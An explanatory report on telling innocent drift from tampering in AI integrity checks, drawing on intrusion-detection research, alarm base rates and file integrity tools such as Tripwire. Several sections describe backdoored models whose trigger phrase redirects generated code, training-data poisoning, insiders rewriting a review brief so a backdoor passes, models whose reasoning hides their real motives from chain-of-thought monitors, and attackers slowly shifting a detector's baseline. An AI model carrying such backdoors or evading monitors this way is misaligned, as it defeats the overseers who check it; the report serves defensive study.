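# Telling innocent drift from tampering in AI integrity and monitoring signals

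## What an integrity alarm measures

Companies that build and run AI models check them automatically, partly to catch anyone who secretly alters a model. Each check measures something about the system, such as a fingerprint of its files or the average score of its answers, and raises an alarm if the result differs from a reference by more than a set limit. But AI systems also change for ordinary reasons, and these changes can set off the same alarm as an attack. Security engineers met this problem decades ago with software that watches files and networks for intruders, but AI adds new things to watch and new reasons for them to vary.

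Suppose a coding assistant answers noticeably worse than it did last week. The company may have released an approved update, or a programmer may have introduced a bug. The model may have moved to chips that round numbers slightly differently, which can change which words the model chooses. The mix of users may also have changed. When students come back from a holiday and send half the questions, the average answer looks different although the model is the same. Or someone may have attacked the system by swapping the model for another or editing the instructions it receives.

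Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, reported this symptom in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes the company made itself, not to an attack. On March 4 engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, because some users had waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen. On March 26 they shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 they added an instruction to keep answers short, and a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's staff at first struggled to tell the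 complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and their own tests did not reproduce the problem.

### The parts that can change

A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to each other. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as the process in which a model generates outputs from an input. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, often to suit a model to a specific task. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. More ordinary software surrounds the model, including a chat interface, filters, tools, and a system prompt, which holds the company's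 standing instructions and comes before the user's messages.

The Claude Code changes were all in that outer software. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the inference layer was unaffected, so a check of the weights would presumably have passed throughout the incident.

An attacker can tamper with a system in much the same places. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description, lists the weights, the architecture (how the network is laid out), the configuration and the execution environment. Attackers can reach these through routes such as compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampered build processes.

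In this report, the baseline is the reference state or distribution that a check compares its observations against. Benign variation is the range of differences from the baseline that honest operation produces. Drift is change that occurs without anyone trying to subvert the system, for example through an approved update, a bug, hardware noise or a shift in use. Machine learning engineers often use "drift" more narrowly, for a shift in the data that a model receives. Tampering is deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data, its serving software or its instructions. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" only for secret interference with a system's development, which would exclude an intruder editing the system prompt of a finished product.

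### Three kinds of signal

The simplest check on a model's weights is to compare hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different string. The company records the hash of the approved model, then periodically recomputes it on the copy that serves users. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends this check for inference, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. The check is much harder to use during training because the weights change too often to have a stable hash to compare with.

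A hash comparison shows only whether two files are equal or different, and any approved fine-tuning makes them different. Quantization, which stores weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, can also cause a mismatch without tampering, because it can produce slightly different files on different machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) uses the term "detection floor" for the smallest amount of tampering that a test can distinguish from such differences. Finer checks subtract the old weights from the new ones and examine the difference.

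Monitors of runtime behaviour compare what the system does now with what it did in a period that its operators trust. They may measure the answers to a fixed set of test questions, the share of requests that the model refuses, or the mix of requests coming in. Exact comparison rarely works, because a model can answer the same question differently twice in a row. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects the difficulties of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Once a system is in use, correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or missing, so a monitor may detect that the answers have changed when nobody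 can tell whether they have become worse.

**Monitors of the chain of thought.** A person or a second model reads the first model's reasoning for signs of deceptive or harmful intent before the output takes effect. Banerjee and Aarne count this among the methods of AI control, a field that tries to make a model safe to use even if someone has already compromised it. The monitor usually has no earlier copy of the text, so it compares the reasoning with a description of what should not be there, such as a plan to mislead the user, or with the action that follows. Its baseline is the model's reasoning on ordinary work, some of which is clumsy, wrong or oddly worded without any bad intent. The method depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. If the model acts for reasons it doesn't write down, the text will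 look innocent.

### Who approved the change

An AI system has integrity if it is "free from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. This definition comes from Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They take the idea from information security, where integrity stands beside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the service running). They distinguish sabotage, which makes the model less capable, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker's interests. One example of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

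An instrument can measure how far a model has changed from its baseline, but even a precise measurement can't show whether the change was authorised. That depends on who had the right to approve the change and whether they did. Banerjee and Aarne therefore ask for records as well as hashes. They say more than one person should have to authorise a deployment, and logs should show who approved it, which tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave.

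An experiment from November 2026 isolates this point. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, made many fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model that writes code. Some had a backdoor: when a request contained a trigger phrase, the code they wrote contacted a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of the one ending in ".test" that the user had named. A script compared each version's weights with the original's and printed one page listing the words that the fine-tuning had affected most. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, read this page along with a brief, which stated in a few sentences what the update was supposed to change. It then scored the probability that the update did something security-relevant outside the brief, from 0 to 100.

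When the brief ruled out changes of address, the model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 clean ones. Bulut then rewrote the brief to permit the redirect, leaving the pages and the weights behind them unchanged, and the model flagged 1 of the 47. One version's score fell from 93 to 5, although the model reported the same finding both times and the second time marked it as covered by the brief.

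The size of the change did not identify the backdoor either. One number on the page measured how unusual the most strongly affected word was compared with 22 clean fine-tunings. On a backdoored page that Bulut prints, the row that reveals the redirect scored 9.9. When Bulut measured each clean fine-tuning against the others, their top rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The particular word and the place where it appeared identified the redirect.

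The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model with less compute by adding small matrices to it, and Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. More important for authorisation, Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, so someone who can rewrite the brief can get a backdoor through. Banerjee and Aarne worry about such people, namely employees with legitimate access and above all executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. The log may then hold a valid approval even though almost nobody knows what the change does. The word "secret" in their definition covers this case, which "unauthorised" alone might not.

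### Thresholds and error rates

Most checks other than a plain hash produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Bulut set this threshold at 50. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The invented counts below show this trade-off for a monitor that scores 1,000 cases, 950 innocent and 50 attacks.

| Alarm if the score is above | Innocent cases with an alarm (of 950) | False positive rate | Attacks with an alarm (of 50) | Detection rate |
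|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 190 | 20% | 48 | 96% |
| 50 | 57 | 6% | 40 | 80% |
| 70 | 19 | 2% | 25 | 50% |

*All counts are invented.*

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of real attacks or faults that do. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, whether or not they raise an alarm, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Moving the threshold changes the false positive rate and the detection rate but not the base rate. In practice the base rate is usually unknown and often far below 5%, and research on intrusion detection has shown that the probability that an alarm is correct depends heavily on it.

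Estimating a false positive rate takes many innocent cases. Bulut recorded 7 alarms in 320 clean versions, a rate of 2.2%, but a worse detector could also produce a low count by chance. Before the test, Bulut therefore set a limit of 9 alarms, low enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was under 5%. Ten clean models would have been too few to support that conclusion.

Researchers often also report the AUC (or AUROC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every attack scores above every innocent case. A monitor with an excellent AUC can still raise too many false alarms if its operators set the threshold too low.

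*USAD* (2026) tests a detector of manipulated images on both harmless drift and an attack. The detector compares a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set of clean ones. The drift came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same kinds of photographs, and the attack used pictures with tiny pixel changes computed to mislead an image classifier. Two versions of the detector's score caught every manipulated batch and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. The AUC was nearly perfect, so the scores separated drift from attack almost completely. The false alarms came from the threshold, which was set on the assumption that harmless pictures follow exactly the same distribution as the reference set. With the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless batches raised an alarm, the detector still caught almost all the manipulated ones.

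That remedy requires samples of the harmless drift in advance, and the scores for harmless drift and tampering must barely overlap. If an attacker keeps the change within the range of benign variation, no threshold can cleanly separate the two.

### Did it change, was it authorised, is it harmful?

After an alarm, investigators may need to answer three separate questions, which are whether anything changed, whether the change was authorised, and whether it is harmful. They can look for a change by comparing the system with a baseline, check authorisation in approval records, and assess harm by testing what the system now does.

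In real cases, whether a change was authorised does not determine whether it did harm. The instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code on April 16 made the product worse, although the company had authorised it after several weeks of internal testing. Bulut's experiment included an unauthorised change that did no damage. Some versions had a hidden rule that renamed a variable in the code, and wrote one command-line option in its long form, whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The standard brief did not allow this. Later work on fine-tuned models tries to build such distinctions into the check itself by defining which kinds of change are acceptable.

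A system can also be compromised without any change since the baseline. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. If the company takes its reference hash after such training, the backdoor is part of the baseline. The hash will then match every time and the monitor will raise no alarm, although the model is neither authorised in that form nor safe.

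Many organisations have not decided which of these questions to take up first when an alarm goes off. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues called it "unclear" what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. Engineers who suspect a bug will want to restore the previous version at once, but if the cause is an intruder, a hasty restoration can destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in and leave the stolen password working.

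## Intrusion detection and the cost of false alarms

People in computer security have worked with alarms of this kind for more than four decades. An intrusion detection system is software that reads a computer or network's records of its own activity, called audit records or logs, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. False alarms turned out to limit these systems more than the difficulty of recognising attacks, which had looked like the harder problem at first. The reasons apply to any check for rare tampering amid constant innocent change.

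### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Signature detection software searches for patterns that engineers have specified in advance as signs of an attack, such as a certain string of bytes in a network packet. Anomaly detection software learns a baseline of normal behavior for a user, a program or a network and reports whatever departs from it.

The second approach goes back to Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesized that someone who breaks into a system will use it abnormally. For example, a thief with a stolen password may log in at odd hours or open files that the account's owner never touches. The model therefore keeps a statistical profile of each user's activity, such as the number of failed logins per hour, and compares new records with it. In one simple version, a value counts as abnormal if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from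 the average. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1 value in 16 lies more than four standard deviations from the average, whatever the distribution. On a system that writes a million records a day, that bound allows up to 62,500 alarms a day.

Signature-based detectors catch known attacks quickly but tend to miss new ones, so engineers have to keep updating the list of signatures. Anomaly detectors can detect new attacks, as well as employees who abuse their legitimate access, but they also flag harmless activity that happens to be new.

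### How often an alarm is right

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how few false alarms an intrusion detection system must produce to be useful. The example is a hypothetical site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in 10 records, so the base rate of attack records is 2 in 100,000.

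Write I for "this record belongs to an intrusion" and A for "this record raises an alarm". The detection rate is then P(A|I) and the false positive rate P(A|not I), where the bar means "given". The security officer who receives an alarm needs to know the reverse, P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / ( P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I) )

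The top line is the share of all records that are real attacks and raise an alarm. The bottom line adds the share that are innocent and raise one anyway. Suppose that the detector never misses an attack, so P(A|I) = 1, and that 1 innocent record in 1,000 raises an alarm:

P(I|A) = 0.00002 × 1 / ( 0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.001 ) ≈ 0.02

The detector flags every intrusion record and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 innocent ones, yet only 2% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 innocent records instead, 67% of its alarms would be real.

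| False positive rate | Attack records with an alarm | Innocent records with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

*Detection is perfect in every row; counts are rounded.*

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such probabilities by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The detector is almost always correct here when it raises no alarm, because almost every record is innocent.

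For rare attacks, the odds that an alarm is real are roughly the base rate times the detection rate, divided by the false positive rate. Better detection helps little, since catching all attack records instead of 70% of them raises the last figure in the table only from 58% to 67%. An alarm is more likely real than false only when the false positive rate is below the base rate times the detection rate, which here is about 1 in 50,000.

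The result depends mostly on the base rate, which is a guess. Axelsson found it difficult to get figures for real intrusions and assumed one or two attempts a day, which seemed reasonable. If attacks were ten times as common, 17% of the alarms in the first row would be real, and if they were a tenth as common, 0.2% would be. The calculation also assumes that all intrusions are equally easy to detect. Axelsson had no computer security experiments on how many false alarms the officer would tolerate, and relied instead on research on power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

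### What changes when records are grouped

Because an officer investigates incidents rather than single records, Axelsson also bundles every ten records into one event. The day then has 100,000 events, two of which are attacks. The base rate is still 2 in 100,000, so the percentages in the table do not change, but the officer has fewer alarms to check. Along with the 2 real alarms, the officer sees 100 false ones at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, or 1 false one at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

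This holds only if the false positive rate applies to whole events. Suppose the software still checks each record separately, and its 1,000 false alarms are scattered across the day. Grouping then merges the 20 real alarms into 2 but barely reduces the number of false ones, so only 0.2% of the flagged events are attacks. If harmless activity instead sets off alarms in long bursts, grouping removes more false alarms than real ones, and the officer is better off.

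The base rate is higher when it is measured over larger units. If a site has 30 machines and intruders attack two of them each day, the base rate per machine per day is almost 7%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, nearly every alarm would then be real. But each machine writes about 33,000 records a day, so this rate allows only one false alarm in some 33 million records. The difficulty is now in achieving such a low false positive rate. Anyone who quotes a false positive rate for an integrity check therefore has to say whether it is per file, per answer, per conversation or per day.

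### Why laboratory results did not carry over

Several detectors with test results published by 2000 raised between ten and a thousand times as many false alarms as Axelsson's setting allows. All the anomaly detectors in the comparison missed the target by a factor of at least ten. A few other detectors came close to meeting it, including the best entry in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

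Even that good result is open to doubt, because the DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, modelled partly on a US Air Force base. When the testers introduced attacks that were new to the systems, detection rates fell sharply, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not rise because the testers had varied the attacks between training and test but not the harmless traffic. A detector with a very narrow definition of normal traffic would do well in such a test but badly on a network where people keep installing new programs.

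Ten years later, Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why hardly anyone ran machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks, despite so much research. They compared intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, and a spelling checker can fix many of the errors that text-recognition software makes. But a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do far more harm.

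The tasks also differ in their training data. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector usually sees only normal traffic and treats everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data contain every kind of normal behaviour, which is the "closed world" assumption the title refers to. Real traffic violates this assumption because it varies enormously from hour to hour and is full of oddities produced by faulty but innocent software.

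Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what an anomaly detector reports and what its operator needs to know. A detector can establish that a machine sent far more data last night than usual, but the operator wants to know whether the cause was a thief or a new backup job. The answer may depend on local policy, since a company may forbid file sharing that one university permits. Sommer and Paxson advised aiming each detector at a narrow, well-understood threat and finding out exactly what it responds to before trusting a good score.

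### Alarms that are correct and harmless

Large organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, where a team of analysts decides which ones need action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied how these analysts judge alarms. They surveyed 20 practitioners online to decide what to ask about, then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, mostly for about an hour each, and sorted the transcripts by theme. Five of the centres worked for outside customers, and five were in the UK. The sample was small, and it was not random because the researchers reached participants through senior managers they already knew.

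In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and two disagreed. The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false but that the team still had to look at them. When the interviewers asked what "false" meant, they found that it covered two kinds of alarm. Some alarms report an event that did not happen. Many others, which one incident responder called benign triggers, report a real event that has a legitimate explanation. One centre received many alarms about outdated versions of Java, all accurate, from companies that had many outdated copies.

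Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. This may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a serious problem with their tools, a finding that surprised many academics. For an integrity check, the typical benign trigger is a hash that no longer matches because someone installed an approved update. It counts as a false positive because the case is innocent, but a more accurate detector would still flag it, since only people in the organisation know that the update was approved.

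Analysts often do not get that knowledge. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but did not know the cause. It was a new security tool that nobody had mentioned. Another team spent time investigating a heavy flow of data from a customer to a second company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. In the survey, 15 of 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with configuration changes was difficult but necessary for judging an alert, and one disagreed.

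Analysts trusted an alarm more when they could see why it had gone off. Commercial tools often supply a single sentence and keep the detection rule secret, and one analyst said he could not respect an alarm that came without a reason. Analysts also preferred alarms that combined several sources, especially under rules they had written for their own network. Alahmadi and colleagues turned these complaints into five requirements. An alarm should be reliable, come with an explanation, support the analyst's own reasoning, include context such as the customer's working hours, and adapt to the network. They did not build or test a tool that meets these requirements. People also seem to find explanation hard. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) report that operators often sort alarms correctly but struggle to justify their decisions.

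The interviews could not show how common benign triggers are. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides counts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where a team of nine guards a network with more than 17,000 users. The researchers obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and classified the 14.4 million from the last 20 months of that period.

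| Cause of the alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside firms the centre had hired to probe its defences. About 2.6 million more were for information only, mostly reports that the logging software had failed. To identify benign triggers, the researchers and two of the centre's analysts reviewed each alert category and listed machines known to trigger alerts for harmless reasons. They counted only clear cases, so 49% is a minimum for this network. The network is unusually open, with scientists connecting from all over the world, so a bank or a ministry might see a different mix of alerts.

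The centre's staff could not always recognise their own activity. Yang and colleagues ranked attackers by the number of days they had tried to get in. The most persistent address, active on 573 days, belonged to an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

### Alarm fatigue and missed attacks

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people who see too many false alarms to ignore or rush through all alarms, including the real ones. Axelsson expected it, and cited security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for nothing. There is good evidence that false alarms waste time, but much weaker evidence that they cause analysts to miss attacks.

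Researchers most often cite the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A newly bought detection tool detected the attackers' malicious software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, which is plausible but unproven. The company had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because teams that don't trust their alarms fear that an automatic response will disrupt the business.

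*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect directly. Fifty-one volunteers at a US university, many of them computing students, played junior analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other, a rate closer to what real systems produce. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were.

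| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed on for investigation | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The second group worked about 40% longer, but the difference in the share of attacks caught was not statistically significant. Most of the fall from 80% to 33% follows from Axelsson's arithmetic. If people wrongly pass on about a fifth of innocent alarms, the figure will drop from 80% to about 40% merely because they now see 43 innocent alarms and 7 real ones. Still, the experiment can't rule out fatigue. Each person in the second group had only seven attacks to find, the group caught a smaller share of them on average (69% against 78%), and the session lasted under an hour, whereas analysts do this work for years.

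Attacks may have to be rarer still before people start to overlook them. The experiment's write-up compares its result with work by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people were worse at detecting malicious emails when only about 1% of emails were malicious. It also describes a study by Dutt and colleagues, in which people trained on a set with many real attacks later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on a set with few. Some of the errors that people attribute to tiredness may therefore come from a lack of practice at recognising real attacks.

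The supercomputing centre's records point to a different cause of missed attacks, the lack of any relevant alert. Eleven attacks succeeded there during the period for which Yang and colleagues had alert data. Analysts discovered seven through the network monitor. It raised no relevant alert for the other four, which were reported by account owners or through other channels and involved such things as a small theft of data or a few phishing emails from a stolen account. In one of the seven, someone was using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. The analysts caught it from a single relevant alert among 24,921 that day, because they had written a rule for this behaviour after an earlier incident. The data don't include attacks that everyone missed, and nearly a quarter of the classified alerts remain unexplained.

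Newer industry surveys don't settle whether alert fatigue causes missed threats. *What the 2025 SANS Detection & Response Survey Reveals*, a blog post by the detection software vendor Stamus Networks, states that it does, but a survey can only record that staff believe this, since it can't count the attacks they overlooked.

### Removing causes and waiting for more evidence

If a few innocent causes produce most alarms, a team can deal with those causes instead of with each alarm. Julisch took up this idea in 2001 in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, after an IBM service division asked for help with thousands of alarms a day. His fuller account, *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* (2003), reported that a few dozen persistent root causes generally account for more than 90% of a system's alarms. A typical root cause is a machine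 whose faulty network software breaks every message into fragments, which resembles a known attack.

To find such causes, Julisch's method merges similar alarms into a general description. Thousands of alarms with different times and addresses might become a single line, such as "fragmented traffic from the web server to outside machines, on weekdays". An analyst then investigates that line once. The patent application *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms* lists possible responses: repairing a broken component, correcting a setting, blocking an attacker, or filtering out future alarms that probably have the same harmless origin. Al-Mamory and Zhang likewise found, in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering*, that most root causes were not attacks.

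Repairing the machine is safer than filtering out the alarms it sets off, because a filter also hides any attack that matches it, and an intruder who learns of the filter can exploit it. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues faced this choice with a customer that sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off the alarm for a database attack, but the team could not switch the rule off because real attackers use the same words.

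Some researchers would rather write better rules than deal with false alarms afterwards. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) want to improve alerts at their source, and *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of analysts' unnecessary work to unspecific rules. However, a more specific rule catches fewer variations of the same attack.

A team can also wait for more than one alarm before acting. In the first row of Axelsson's table, one alarm means a 2% chance of an attack. A second alarm about the same activity would raise it to 95%, provided that innocent activity is no more likely to set off a second alarm than a first. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) calculated how long a company should wait before acting against a suspicious user. The best policy was often too complicated to use, so they derived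 a simpler one that looks only a short way ahead. In their simulations, the simpler policy did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

Benign triggers undermine that condition, because the same innocent cause tends to set off the same alarm repeatedly. The forgotten scanner on Yang and colleagues' list was active on 573 days, and each further alarm about it made an attack look more likely without adding any evidence. Repetition helps most when the signals come from independent sources, which is one reason analysts prefer alarms that combine several sources. Waiting also gives a real intruder time to act. In November 2021 an attacker found an unprotected database at the supercomputing centre at 3:42 a.m. and was downloading files to the server two minutes later.

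### When the baseline follows the attacker

Operators of anomaly detectors can also reduce false alarms by letting the detector relearn its baseline from recent data. Otherwise every lasting innocent change, such as a new office or a growing customer base, would keep setting off alarms. But Axelsson noted that an attacker may teach a self-learning system to treat the attack as normal.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when traffic on some route exceeds the previous week's level by more than 20%. An attacker who adds 10% each week never sets it off, and after eight weeks the traffic has more than doubled. A detector with a fixed baseline would have raised an alarm in the second week, when the total increase reached 21%. But it would also have raised that alarm if ordinary business growth had increased traffic at the same rate.

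Rubinstein and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), using traffic data from Abilene, a network that connected US universities. Their detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network. It relearned these patterns every week and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic did not fit them. To flood one route later without being noticed, the simulated attacker first sent junk traffic along it while the detector was learning, so that large swings there became part of the normal pattern. Some versions of the attack did this within a week, and others increased the junk traffic slowly over many weeks.

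Moderate amounts of junk made the later flood much more likely to escape detection. They also worsened the detector's trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, so its operators could not recover the lost performance just by moving the threshold. Ordinary principal component analysis finds patterns with high variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, instead used a measure of spread based on medians, which extreme values hardly move, and a threshold to match. The same poisoning had little effect on this version.

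Medians resist an attacker only while most of the training data are untampered. They also can't be used to determine whether a lasting shift in most of the data came from customers or from an attacker who slowly imitated them. To distinguish the two, an operator needs an older baseline that the detector cannot update and a record of why the newer baseline differs from it.

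## File integrity checks on software that is updated

A file integrity checker keeps the same reference hash for each file until a person approves a new one, so an attacker can't gradually shift its baseline. But every legitimate update also sets off alarms until someone approves the files it changed. On a machine that updates often, approving these changes is most of the work of running the checker.

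### What a mismatch proves

Hashes have a fixed length, so there are far more possible files than hashes, and many files share each hash. The check works only if nobody can find a harmful file with the same hash as an approved one. Finding such a file by trial and error takes about 2^(n−1) attempts on average for an n-bit hash, or about 33,000 for 16 bits and 1.7 × 10^38 for 128 bits.

*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) reports that a computer of the time could find a replacement for a Unix workstation's login program with the same 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds, and one with the same 32-bit checksum in four hours. A search by 130 workstations over several weeks found no match for a 128-bit hash.

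Making a checksum longer is not enough to prevent forgery. Engineers designed the short checksums to catch transmission errors, and anyone who knows the formula can construct a file that produces a given result. A cryptographic hash function should make this infeasible, but even these functions can fail with time. Cryptographers later learned to construct two files with the same hash under MD5, one of the functions that Kim and Spafford used by default. Newer systems generally use SHA-256, which produces a longer hash.

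With a sound hash function, a mismatch proves that the file has changed but doesn't show why. Adding a backdoor to the login program would change about half the bits of the hash, and so would correcting a spelling mistake in its help text.

### Tripwire and its rules for acceptable change

Kim and Spafford wrote Tripwire, a file integrity checker for Unix computers, in 1992, after a series of break-ins on the internet had left administrators struggling to find all the intruders' backdoors. *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire*, also by Kim and Spafford, gives the example of Ellen, who runs 50 machines. She discovers that someone logged in to several of them at 3 a.m. with full privileges and deleted the audit files. Without a baseline, she would have to inspect every program on those machines to find the ones the intruder had replaced.

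The administrator starts with a clean machine, disconnected from any network. A configuration file lists the files and directories to watch and which attributes to check for each, such as owner, size, modification time and hash. Tripwire records these values in a database, which the administrator moves to a disk that nobody can write to over the network. On later runs, perhaps every night, Tripwire recomputes the values and reports any difference that the configuration file does not permit, with the expected and observed values side by side.

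Most files on a working computer are supposed to change, so Kim and Spafford supplied ready-made rules for common types of file.

| Type of file | Changes that Tripwire ignores | Example of a change that it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file | Time of last access | Any change to the contents |
| Log file | Size, hash, times of access and modification | A new owner |
| Growing log file | Increase in size, hash, times of access and modification | A decrease in size |

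This is an early form of graded integrity, which defines integrity by how much or what kind of change is allowed instead of by exact equality. Such a definition can miss tampering that stays within the allowed change. Under the rule for growing logs, Tripwire reports when an intruder deletes the lines that record a break-in, because the log shrinks. But it misses the tampering if the intruder overwrites those lines with innocent ones of the same length, because the size stays the same and the rule doesn't check the hash, which would have revealed the edit.

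Kim and Spafford preferred to set such rules in advance rather than filter the finished report, because a general filter can remove an important line. People and programs open thousands of files a day, so administrators generally don't want every new access time reported. But if an administrator plants a file that no one has a reason to open, to catch snoopers, a filter that removes all access-time changes would hide the fact that someone opened it.

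When a reported change proves harmless, the administrator updates the database so that Tripwire stops reporting it. Tripwire can prompt the administrator about each file in turn. Kim and Spafford warned against automating this step too far, since the review matters as much as the alarms. Administrators told them that updating was among the most important features, because files kept changing for unforeseen reasons. Some sites had caught intruders with Tripwire. Others had discovered that a colleague had updated a machine without telling anyone, and at least one had found a failing disk. Kim and Spafford had not expected the last two uses, and they do not report how many cases had each cause.

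### Reconciling an update with the change record

A single upgrade can alter a large part of a system. *SLEUTH* (2018) describes a tool that reconstructs attacks from audit logs and also reports tests of it on servers that were not under attack. On one Ubuntu Linux server, an upgrade changed 110 software packages. Several thousand program and script files changed during the test period.

Suppose an administrator upgrades 110 packages one night, under a change ticket that lists each package and its new version. The next morning, the integrity checker reports 3,000 changed files. To sort them, the administrator checks whether each file belongs to a package on the ticket and whether its hash matches that of the same file in the approved package.

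| Explanation for the change | Files |
|---|---|
| The new hash equals the one for that file in an approved package | 2,940 |
| An installation script in an approved package wrote or edited the file | 52 |
| A colleague changed a setting under another ticket | 7 |
| None on record | 1 |

*All counts are invented.*

A script can confirm the 2,940 exact matches in seconds. The 52 files take longer because their contents may depend on the machine and they have no published hashes. The administrator could run the same upgrade on a spare machine and compare the results. The remaining file might be an undocumented repair or a backdoor, so it should be investigated. The administrator should approve the other 2,999 only after these checks. Approving everything that changed on Tuesday night would be quicker, but it would also add any intruder's file to the new baseline, and an intruder who knew the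 maintenance schedule could time an attack to coincide with an upgrade.

This method works only if the packages are genuine, which developers guarantee with digital signatures. A developer signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use it to create signatures. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes how this works in Alpine Linux. The signature covers a part of the package that holds the installation scripts and a hash of everything else, so changing any file makes the check fail. Volunteers can therefore distribute copies without the private key.

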